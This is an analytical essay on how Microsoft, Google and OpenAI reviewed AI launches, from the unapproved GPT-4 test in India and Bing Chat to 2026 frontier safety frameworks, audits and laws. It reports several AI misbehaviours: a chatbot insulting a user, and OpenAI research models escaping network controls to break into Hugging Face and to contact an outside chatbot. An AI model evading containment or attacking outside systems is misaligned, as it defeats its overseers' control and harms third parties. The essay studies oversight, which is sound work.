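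This approach suits a general-purpose model better than a Sensitive Uses case does, because the experts can start with the model's abilities and then work out whom those abilities might harm. Several months' notice also gives a team time to build a filter or change its plans. But Aether could only advise. Microsoft has not published the studies, so outsiders can't compare the recommendations with the products. The description of this approach comes from Horvitz, Aether's co-founder.

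GPT-4 became publicly available in March 2023, so Aether was probably studying it in 2022, the year of the India test. It isn't known whether the experts were told about the test or had any say in it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's joint board with OpenAI, the Deployment Safety Board, had a more formal role. In an update for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them. They had also agreed that a model that reached certain capability thresholds had to go to the board before its first release or before either company deployed it downstream, for instance in a product.

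A threshold like this lets a model's abilities alone trigger the review, so nobody has to predict every use. Microsoft has not published the thresholds. In its account, Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021 but gives no date for the thresholds, which may have come later. Part of the review is finding out what the model can do, so somebody must test it enough beforehand to notice that it has crossed a threshold. Microsoft doesn't explain who does this earlier testing or what happens if they fail to notice.

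Staff prepared what Microsoft calls "detailed artefacts" for the board. These recorded how the two companies had identified, measured and tried to reduce a model's risks. They could include the results of deliberate attacks on the model and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. Part of the method came from Microsoft's older review, since staff drew on the Responsible AI Standard as well as OpenAI's experience of releasing models.

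After the joint review, Microsoft ran its own safety review of the model inside a particular product, where the company could add safeguards and measure their effect.

An invented example shows why both stages are useful. Suppose the artefacts show that a model gives wrong medical advice in 4% of its answers. The joint board lets it go ahead, provided each product team tests it again. Microsoft then connects the model to a search engine. Reliable websites correct some of its mistakes, but it also repeats claims from people selling miracle cures, and the error rate rises to 6%. Nobody could have measured this increase by testing the model alone. The reviewers can now tell the team to exclude certain websites, or hold the product back.

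| Check | What started it | What the reviewers examined | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Uses review | A possible serious effect on people | A product, feature or customer deal | Set binding requirements; send hard cases to top executives |
| Aether's Laser study | A decision to study a new technology | A system's abilities and likely problems | Advise |
| Deployment Safety Board | A capability threshold | A model and the two companies' records of its risks | Review before release; its power to refuse is not public |
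| Microsoft's later safety review | The plan to put the model in a product | The product with its safeguards | Check that the safeguards work before release |

The last column shows the main gap in Microsoft's description. Microsoft doesn't name the board's members, explain how they reached decisions, or say whether one company could go ahead if the other objected. It says the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, but not whether the board ever turned one down.

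### Two chatbots in India

Microsoft tested two kinds of chatbot on Bing users in India. They are easy to confuse because people complained about strange replies and Microsoft at first acknowledged only the older chatbot.

| | Older chat feature | GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| When | From late 2020 | 2022 |
| Technology | "Earlier models", according to Microsoft | A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not released |
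| Microsoft's position | Confirmed the tests in February 2023 | Denied using GPT-4 in June 2024, then confirmed it |
| Joint board | No known review | No prior approval |

Microsoft gave Semafor the late 2020 date. The older feature was code-named Sydney, and Microsoft told Futurism that it, too, ran on earlier models.

In November 2022 an Indian user named Gupta argued with a Bing chatbot. Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot called her "irrelevant and doomed" and, when she said she might share screenshots, told her that would be futile. Another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied to complaints there didn't seem to know what the chatbot was.

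The claim about GPT-4 became public in June 2024, in a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, said some of its employees believed the new Bing in India contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

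Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and he had already left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. But he probably believed the story, because he had been prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. His colleagues could have been mistaken.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed the account, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

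Microsoft later abandoned the main part of this denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026. Real users had therefore used GPT-4 before the release that Shaw described as the first.

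Farrow and Marantz, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, also found that Microsoft had run the test without the joint board's clearance. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, but its leadership did not learn at the time that it had gone ahead. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff objected to a proposal and Microsoft then carried it out quietly. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

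Shaw's reference to a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 statement that the joint board's process began in 2021 and had covered GPT-4. The companies may have reorganised or renamed the board in between. Either way, an approval in early 2023 could not have authorised a test in 2022.

Companies constantly try out changes on a small share of users, and sending every one to a joint board would be impractical. But by Microsoft's own description, the board reviewed models before "their first release or downstream deployment". Even if a limited experiment is not a release, as Microsoft could argue, putting an unreleased model into a search engine that the public was using looks like deployment, especially if the users didn't know they were testing it.

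Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She thought the model in India posed no great risk. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and Piedmont Exedra reports that she told the jury OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards commercial products. Her mild judgement of the model is more credible because it did little to help Musk's case. It suggests that the test was unlikely to cause serious harm, but Microsoft still didn't consult the people responsible for assessing that risk before the public used the model.

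It isn't clear which model insulted Gupta. When Microsoft attributed Sydney to earlier models, it had not yet admitted to testing GPT-4 in India, so its statement doesn't settle which model she was using. Her complaint is good evidence that Microsoft had been warned about its chatbots, but weak evidence about GPT-4 in particular.

Witnesses in the Musk trial described a similar disagreement at OpenAI over whether a later model needed a review at all. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass an internal safety board.

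### Bing Chat

Microsoft announced its new Bing, which included a chatbot, on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited number of people. Within days the chatbot had become known for bizarre replies. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours and was "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023).

By Microsoft's account, the company and OpenAI had together attacked the model behind Bing Chat to find weaknesses, and a team with a range of expertise had then attacked the chatbot itself over many rounds. Other testers used it as ordinary people would. Microsoft also built partly automated tests for harmful content, answers unsupported by the sources, and tricks that get around the safeguards. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that much of this work was "without precedent".

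These tests mostly targeted problems that Microsoft had thought of. A chatbot that becomes hostile to its user after a long conversation is harder to catch, since each reply may look only slightly odd. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

There is some truth in this. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 turns hostile. Testers who hold 1,000 ordinary conversations have about a 90% chance of seeing no hostile ones (0.9999^1000). But once the public is having a million conversations a day, about 100 of them will turn hostile.

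Testers can improve these odds, though, by provoking the chatbot and keeping it talking. Microsoft also had evidence from outside the lab, since the complaints from India had been on its own forum since November. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with no complaints. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some.

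Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, too, had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch. Going ahead with the launch would not mean that Microsoft ignored the warning, since it released the chatbot gradually and gave it filters and links to sources. But if the report is right, the company knew about the type of fault that Scott said could not be found in a lab.

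Microsoft soon limited Bing Chat conversations to five turns, after the public complaints. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes the limit as a way to keep the chatbot from going off the rails. Microsoft's update for the UK summit lists limits on conversation length among the steps the company took to manage Bing Chat's risks, and a reader could easily assume that the five-turn limit was there from the start.

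The same update shows that the process was unfinished in October 2023. Bing Chat had received extensive testing, but Microsoft was still putting procedures in place to ensure that its AI Red Team consistently tested every high-risk generative product. The team, which is independent of the product groups, had existed since 2018.

### Google's "green lane" and the Bard evaluation

Google already required a full review of its large language models before launch, and LaMDA, the model behind its chatbot Bard, had been through several. When ChatGPT appeared, the public had seen only limited demonstrations of LaMDA. The reviews may have contributed to Google's caution, along with its concern for its reputation and its search business.

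In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google had created a "green lane" to shorten its reviews and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. A company can shorten reviews without reducing scrutiny by hiring more reviewers or moving chatbots up the queue, but it can also shorten them by dropping tests. Accepting more risk is a separate change, because it allows a product to launch with faults that would previously have held it back, however long the review takes.

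Google probably both made its reviews more efficient and lowered its standards. The former employee's complaints about the intake process suggest that it could save time there. But the company also let products launch with less than perfect scores for fairness, which greater efficiency doesn't explain.

In April 2023 The New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the release of Bard because they thought it could produce inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, reportedly changed their risk evaluation, removing the recommendation against launching and playing down the dangers.

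Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, not a full product launch. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks for the company to consider. Google told Bloomberg (in an article carried by Insurance Journal) that she then sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with safeguards and warnings.

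Gennai and the newspaper disagree about whether the new version made Bard look safer, and settling that would require both documents. But her explanation doesn't contradict the report that the recommendation was missing from the new version, and it implies that she thought the recommendation didn't belong there.

Google's process always let senior executives make the hardest decisions, so they did not breach it simply by approving Bard. They would have decided better if they had seen that two reviewers wanted to stop it. In Microsoft's older security process, executives received a report on such disputes. If Gennai removed the objection, as reported, Google's leaders may not have known about the dispute unless she told them another way.

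If calling a product an experiment takes away the reviewers' right to recommend against it, a company can avoid their refusals by choosing that label. The label was a fair description of Bard, though, since Google opened it in March 2023 to people in two countries who joined a waiting list.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

In March 2023 Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team as part of about 10,000 job cuts. The team had researched possible harms of AI systems and advised product groups on applying the company's principles. According to Bove, Microsoft laid off some members and moved others to product teams.

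In a recording leaked to Platformer, executives told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI's technology in many products as quickly as possible. Calls to slow down were unwelcome. The recording is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than an anonymous recollection, but it shows how executives explained their priorities to one team and doesn't show that they overruled a particular review.

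Microsoft replied that the team had played a "key role" but that it now preferred to place this expertise inside its product and design groups. It said hundreds of people across the company worked on AI ethics. Platformer also reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The largest reduction therefore came before ChatGPT's release, though Microsoft already had access to GPT-4 by then.

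The cuts left product teams without a central group to consult about unfamiliar harms while they were adding a new and poorly understood technology to their products. The cuts did not remove a required approval before release, since the Office of Responsible AI and the joint board with OpenAI were separate bodies.

Google disputed reports that it, too, was cutting back. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in its responsible-AI teams, despite its layoffs in January.

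### Overridden, sped up or working as designed?

The clearest failure was the test in India, which began before the joint board had a chance to object. "Overridden" is not quite the right word for this, because executives override a refusal only when they hear the reviewers' objection and take responsibility for rejecting it. In Bard's case, reviewers did object, but it is unclear whether their objection reached the people who made the decision.

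The review of Bing Chat came closest to working as designed. Microsoft tested the product, added safeguards, released it to a limited group and tightened the rules when problems appeared. But the design was weak because it relied on the public to find faults that earlier users had already reported.

The companies' best defence is that these launches did little known harm at the time. A hostile chatbot upset some people, and limited releases let engineers fix faults that testers might have missed. A long delay would also have hurt the companies and the people who found the chatbots useful. These are reasonable grounds for releasing Bing Chat and Bard gradually, but they don't explain why Microsoft could not have asked the joint board to approve a small trial in India first.

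Kokotajlo's other claim, that the board did nothing after it learned of the India tests, may be the more serious one. By early 2023 there was evidence from real users that a Bing chatbot could become abusive, which was a good reason to ask for an explanation before a wider launch. Shaw answered that reviewers had approved the technology, but he did not say whether they had seen the complaints from India by then.

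## What did frontier safety frameworks take over from these reviews?

Microsoft carried parts of its responsible-AI review into its frontier safety framework, including the written assessments and the organisation that runs the process. There is much less evidence that Google did the same. Both companies' frameworks centre on the idea that a model's abilities should trigger a review, whatever its intended use. That idea seems to have come mostly from newer AI laboratories and from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Executives still make the final decision, as they did in the older reviews, although in 2026 new laws and outside inspectors began to put some pressure on them.

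### The two frameworks in force

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists five abilities that the company watches for in its most advanced models. One would help attackers with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another would help them with highly destructive cyberattacks. The other three are doing expert work without supervision, escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale. Microsoft added the last two to the list in February 2026 and was still working out how to test for them.

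Microsoft first screens models with general tests of skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. It uses only tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, because easier tests would not show which models are becoming more capable than the rest. Staff repeat the screening at several points in training, before release, and at least every six months. If a model looks advanced enough, testers try to bring out everything it can do, for instance by giving it tools or training it further on the dangerous task.

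The testers rate each ability low, medium, high or critical. A model that gives a specialist with a PhD some help with a known weapon is a medium risk, while one that gives meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science education is a high risk. Microsoft does not release a model rated high or critical until safeguards reduce the risk to medium or low.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a similar pattern. Its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1, published in April, adds lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, staff test how close it comes to these levels. If it reaches a critical level, Google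 also requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 Microsoft and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Microsoft also published a longer list of its own commitments, which included both its older responsible-AI programme and the newer concerns (Microsoft, 2023).

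Microsoft started from the testing its teams already did under the Responsible AI Standard. It said it could "build on this practice" by having outside experts attack any highly capable model it trained and test it for dangerous abilities before release. It also promised to write a safety plan before training such a model and to encrypt model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's permission.

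This is good evidence that Microsoft saw its work on frontier models as an extension of its responsible-AI programme. But the list also shows that some of the methods were older than both. Microsoft said that red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) came from cybersecurity, and that the rule requiring testers to be independent of the product team came from the financial industry.

Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to find or set up a forum for developing safety tests. That month Google and the other three companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Microsoft and Google now cite its technical reports in their frameworks. The forum gave the large companies and the newer laboratories a regular way to borrow each other's methods, which makes it harder to say who invented what after 2023.

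### What carried over

| Part | Older reviews | Frameworks in 2026 | Descent or resemblance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment before release | Impact assessments and risk ratings | Test results and an argument for release | Descent at Microsoft, resemblance at Google |
| Named decision-makers | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI; Google's executive council | Microsoft's executives for AI governance; an unnamed body at Google | Descent at Microsoft, no evidence at Google |
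| Escalation to executives | The hardest cases | Every fully assessed model at Microsoft, unless executives delegate; unspecified at Google | Resemblance |
| Red-teaming | Mostly attacks on products | Attacks on models as well, sometimes by outsiders | Partial descent at Microsoft |
| Staged access | Selected customers or a limited preview | Trusted users first | Resemblance |

The link between these reviews and frontier safety frameworks is best documented for the written assessment. Microsoft's teams drew on the Responsible AI Standard when they prepared files for the joint safety board with OpenAI, so the older review directly shaped how the company documented frontier models. That those files then shaped Microsoft's present framework is an inference, because the framework does not mention the board. The starting point has also changed, from the people a system might affect in an impact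 assessment to what the model can do in a capability assessment.

At Google, the earlier reviews and the frontier safety process are similar mainly in vocabulary. The company's AI Principles reviewers were already rating inherent risk in 2022. Staff now rate a frontier model's inherent risk and then its residual risk, the amount left after safeguards. Both terms are standard in corporate risk management, and Google could have taken them from there both times, so the similarity doesn't prove that the frontier process took them from the earlier reviews.

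Microsoft's frontier safety framework gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework. This is the clearest kind of inheritance from the earlier reviews, because an existing organisation took on a new job. On paper, executives are also more involved than in the Sensitive Uses review, where only the hardest cases reached them. But if they usually delegate, the change may be small.

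Under Google's framework, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework doesn't identify this body, which could be Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. The public knew more in 2021 about the executives who decided Google's hard responsible-AI cases than it now knows about the people who make this decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more explicit. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Microsoft had worked in much the same way, with Aether bringing options to top executives, who made the decisions. The two companies had been reviewing models together, so one may have learned from the other. However, no document shows this, and large organisations commonly separate advice from decisions.

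Microsoft has improved on a weakness in its red-teaming under the Standard, which let each division choose its own reviewers. Under the framework, experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside testers, who sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only check Microsoft's tests.

Staged access is harder to trace to these reviews. Custom Neural Voice and Bing Chat were both released to a limited group first, but so are many products that never had an ethics review.

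Google's rules now let it skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Someone therefore has to take responsibility for allowing the release. This is better than what reportedly happened with Bard, when calling the product an experiment took away the reviewers' right to recommend against it.

### What was new

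Like the joint board's thresholds, a trigger based on a model's abilities lets reviewers avoid predicting every use. It also means the product team doesn't make the first decision about whether a review is needed. Microsoft teams judge for themselves whether their products are Sensitive Uses. But the company screens all its own models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, so a team can't avoid screening by describing its model as harmless.

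Thresholds fixed in advance have a similar advantage. Teams chose their own release targets under the Standard, but a capability threshold applies to all of a company's frontier models, so nobody can tailor it to one launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds first among the elements shared by twelve developers' policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

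These thresholds still need a lot of interpretation. Microsoft's thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and the company prefers words to numbers because the science is young and words are more flexible. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. As in the older reviews, two honest reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

A company can also rewrite its thresholds when a model approaches them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra neared the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI could have used the revision to change that threshold, but in September it announced that Astra was its first model to cross it and needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

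The harms in the frameworks are much larger than most of those the older reviewers dealt with. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document with the same title as Microsoft's, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A lending tool that wrongly turned down 100,000 people over five years would not meet that test because the harm, though it might be enormous in total, would come from 100,000 separate decisions.

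The older reviews had no real counterpart to the protection of model weights. A company can switch off a service it regrets launching, but it can't recall stolen weights, and the thief may be able to remove the safeguards. Microsoft limits who can access the weights of its most capable models, encrypts them, and has testers simulate attempts to steal them.

Google uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. For models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded groups. It recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google's teams of AI researchers at about the same cost. Google may accept weaker security if comparable models from other companies are no better protected.

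The frameworks also put conditions on work inside the company. Microsoft already required teams to get approvals before they began development. It now also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough.

Google promises less. If a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before an outside release. If a model could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control, it also requires safeguards before high-risk uses inside the company, but not before further development. Google requires adequate security for the model's weights in all these cases.

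OpenAI has already paused training because of safety concerns. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that in July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After the breach and the early warnings about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports. None of the known refusals by the older review bodies stopped a company from training a model.

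### What stayed behind

Microsoft deliberately left fairness and most questions of rights out of its framework. Its wider governance programme covers harms that depend on local law, culture and use, so the Sensitive Uses criteria still apply to Microsoft's products. The framework gives bias as an example of a remaining risk that Microsoft should describe to whoever builds the model into a product.

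Suppose a company has both kinds of check. They would pick up different things.

| Proposal | Would a Sensitive Uses review cover it? | Would a frontier framework stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple model that ranks rental applicants | Yes, because it affects access to housing | No |
| Live face recognition for police patrols | Yes, because it affects legal status and rights | No |
| A model for summarising research that can also help a science graduate make a known biological weapon | Only if reviewers thought serious misuse was likely enough | Yes, until safeguards reduce the risk |
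| The same model, made safe on weapons, now used to reject tenants | Yes | No |

The last row shows why a company with a good frontier framework still needs the older kind of review. The weapons test doesn't measure how a model treats tenants. At Microsoft, a separate review is supposed to check that. Google also uses its framework alongside its AI Principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, but it removed the list of forbidden applications from those principles in 2025. Google's rights protections therefore became weaker for reasons unrelated to the framework.

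Frontier frameworks have also mostly dropped the older reviewers' reliance on precedent. Each new model needs fresh tests, because an earlier model's results are weak evidence about a more capable successor. Google does something a little like precedent for updates. It can rely on its last assessment if the new version is not meaningfully more capable than the one assessed.

The frameworks also don't provide for refusing a particular customer, as Google Cloud did with the financial firm and Microsoft did with the Californian police. Reviewers decide whether a model is safe enough to offer, then rely on measures such as filters, identity checks and account bans. These measures don't stop a customer who wants to do something unfair but not catastrophic.

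Selective access has returned in a different form. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI offers its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences only to specialists and researchers it has vetted. Microsoft controlled Custom Neural Voice in a similar way. But OpenAI's vetting is meant to keep out attackers, and a vetted laboratory could still use the model in a way that an ethics committee would have rejected.

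### Where did the frameworks come from?

One could argue that the frameworks owe very little to the older reviews. In this view, safety evaluators and newer laboratories came up with the idea, governments spread it, and the large companies then assigned it to offices they already had.

METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, and OpenAI says its governance framework draws on that proposal. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update. Microsoft followed in February 2025.

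The companies' own accounts support this. Microsoft traces its framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024 with the support of several governments. The day the commitments were announced at a summit in Seoul, OpenAI said they included a pledge to publish frameworks like its own. OpenAI has an interest in presenting itself as a model, but Google also cites work by METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government as part of the discussion that informed its framework.

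In autumn 2023, Microsoft responded to the British government's request for information about "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for matching safeguards to a model's growing abilities. Microsoft described its joint board and its responsible-AI offices, but for the policy on developing new models it referred readers to OpenAI, which was training those models.

The joint board is the best evidence against this account. Its processes date from 2021, two years before METR's proposal. If its capability thresholds are equally old, a large company was using the central idea before it had a name. But it was doing so with one of the newer laboratories, and there is no way to tell which of the two came up with the idea.

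Google doesn't clearly belong to either side. Its framework came from Google DeepMind, which was a separate laboratory until Google bought it and had its own safety researchers. The framework could therefore have been new to Google's AI Principles reviewers even though it came from within the company.

The rival account is therefore mostly right about the thresholds and the choice of risks. It is less convincing about the rest of the process at Microsoft, where the older programme supplied the people in charge, a documentation method and the separate review of finished products. Microsoft would otherwise have had to build these before it could use any threshold.

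### Executives still judge their own company

At Microsoft, the executive officers or their delegates decide whether to release a model, and they also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out how dangerous it was. Microsoft has some checks on them, including internal audit, board oversight and protection for employees who report concerns. But people whose company profits from the release still make the final decision, and critics made the same complaint about ethics committees in 2021.

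Google describes its governance in a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin and says Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The criticism is fair, since a reader can't tell who could refuse a release or overrule a refusal.

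Both companies also consider what is already on the market. Google may accept more risk from a model if rivals offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. The argument is sound for one release, but it can cause problems when every company uses it.

Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1% before any company releases a model that helps attackers, and 2% after the first release. Each later model adds only 0.1 points, because attackers already have the first. After five releases the chance is 2.4%, and four of the five companies can say they hardly changed it. If the first company fixes its model, the risk barely falls. Google's reviewers faced a milder version of this problem when rivals' image generators could already depict people.

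OpenAI's board is more independent than a committee of executives. Its Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and can halt the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified during the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Two requests are not many, and the figure became public only because Kolter was giving evidence in court, but Microsoft and Google have never published a comparable figure for their older reviews.

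### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and reviewers examine its safeguards as well as the model itself.

The middle stage deals with a risk that the older reviews largely ignored. When OpenAI's staff use a new model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and it could do damage there before any customer has seen it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and monitors all use of frontier models at this stage.

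OpenAI learned the importance of responding quickly during the research stage. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

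The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. If employees disagree about whether to publish an incident, the advisory group decides. Insiders therefore control what the public learns, much as Google's managers controlled its researchers' papers, although any OpenAI employee can propose a disclosure.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. By November, OpenAI had begun to introduce them.

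A safety case is more demanding than an impact assessment. A team can complete an impact assessment by describing the possible harms and its plans for reducing them, but in a safety case it has to show, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer writes both documents, so how strict they are in practice depends on whether the reviewer is willing to reject them.

### Laws, auditors and inspectors

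The older reviews were voluntary, but the law now requires some of what the frameworks contain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

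These laws have already changed the frameworks. Microsoft names both laws among the reasons for its February revision, along with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own rules, which are sometimes stricter. A company that has published a framework under a legal duty can't quietly drop it the way Meta dropped its responsible-AI team.

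But the companies still write their own thresholds, and the fines are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them. They would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public case.

Some companies have also given outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. METR therefore has better access than Google's outside council would have had and more freedom to publish than Axon's board, but it can't stop a release.

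OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI must agree to the scope of their work, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. An agreed scope can exclude problems that nobody at the company thought to mention, which was also a weakness of the human-rights assessments Google commissioned.

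The White House has asked AI companies to do more, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Microsoft is not among them. Forming a safety team may change little at Google or OpenAI, which already have people doing this work.

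The auditors could matter more, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until then, auditors may have little to judge a company by except the company's own rules.

Even an audit that checked only whether a company had followed its own procedures would be useful. In 2022, an auditor with access to Microsoft's records could have found the unapproved test in India by comparing the models that Bing users were trying with the models that the joint board had approved. Judgements are much harder to audit. If executives follow every step of their framework and conclude that a dangerous model's remaining risk is acceptable, an auditor who checks only whether they followed the steps will find nothing wrong.
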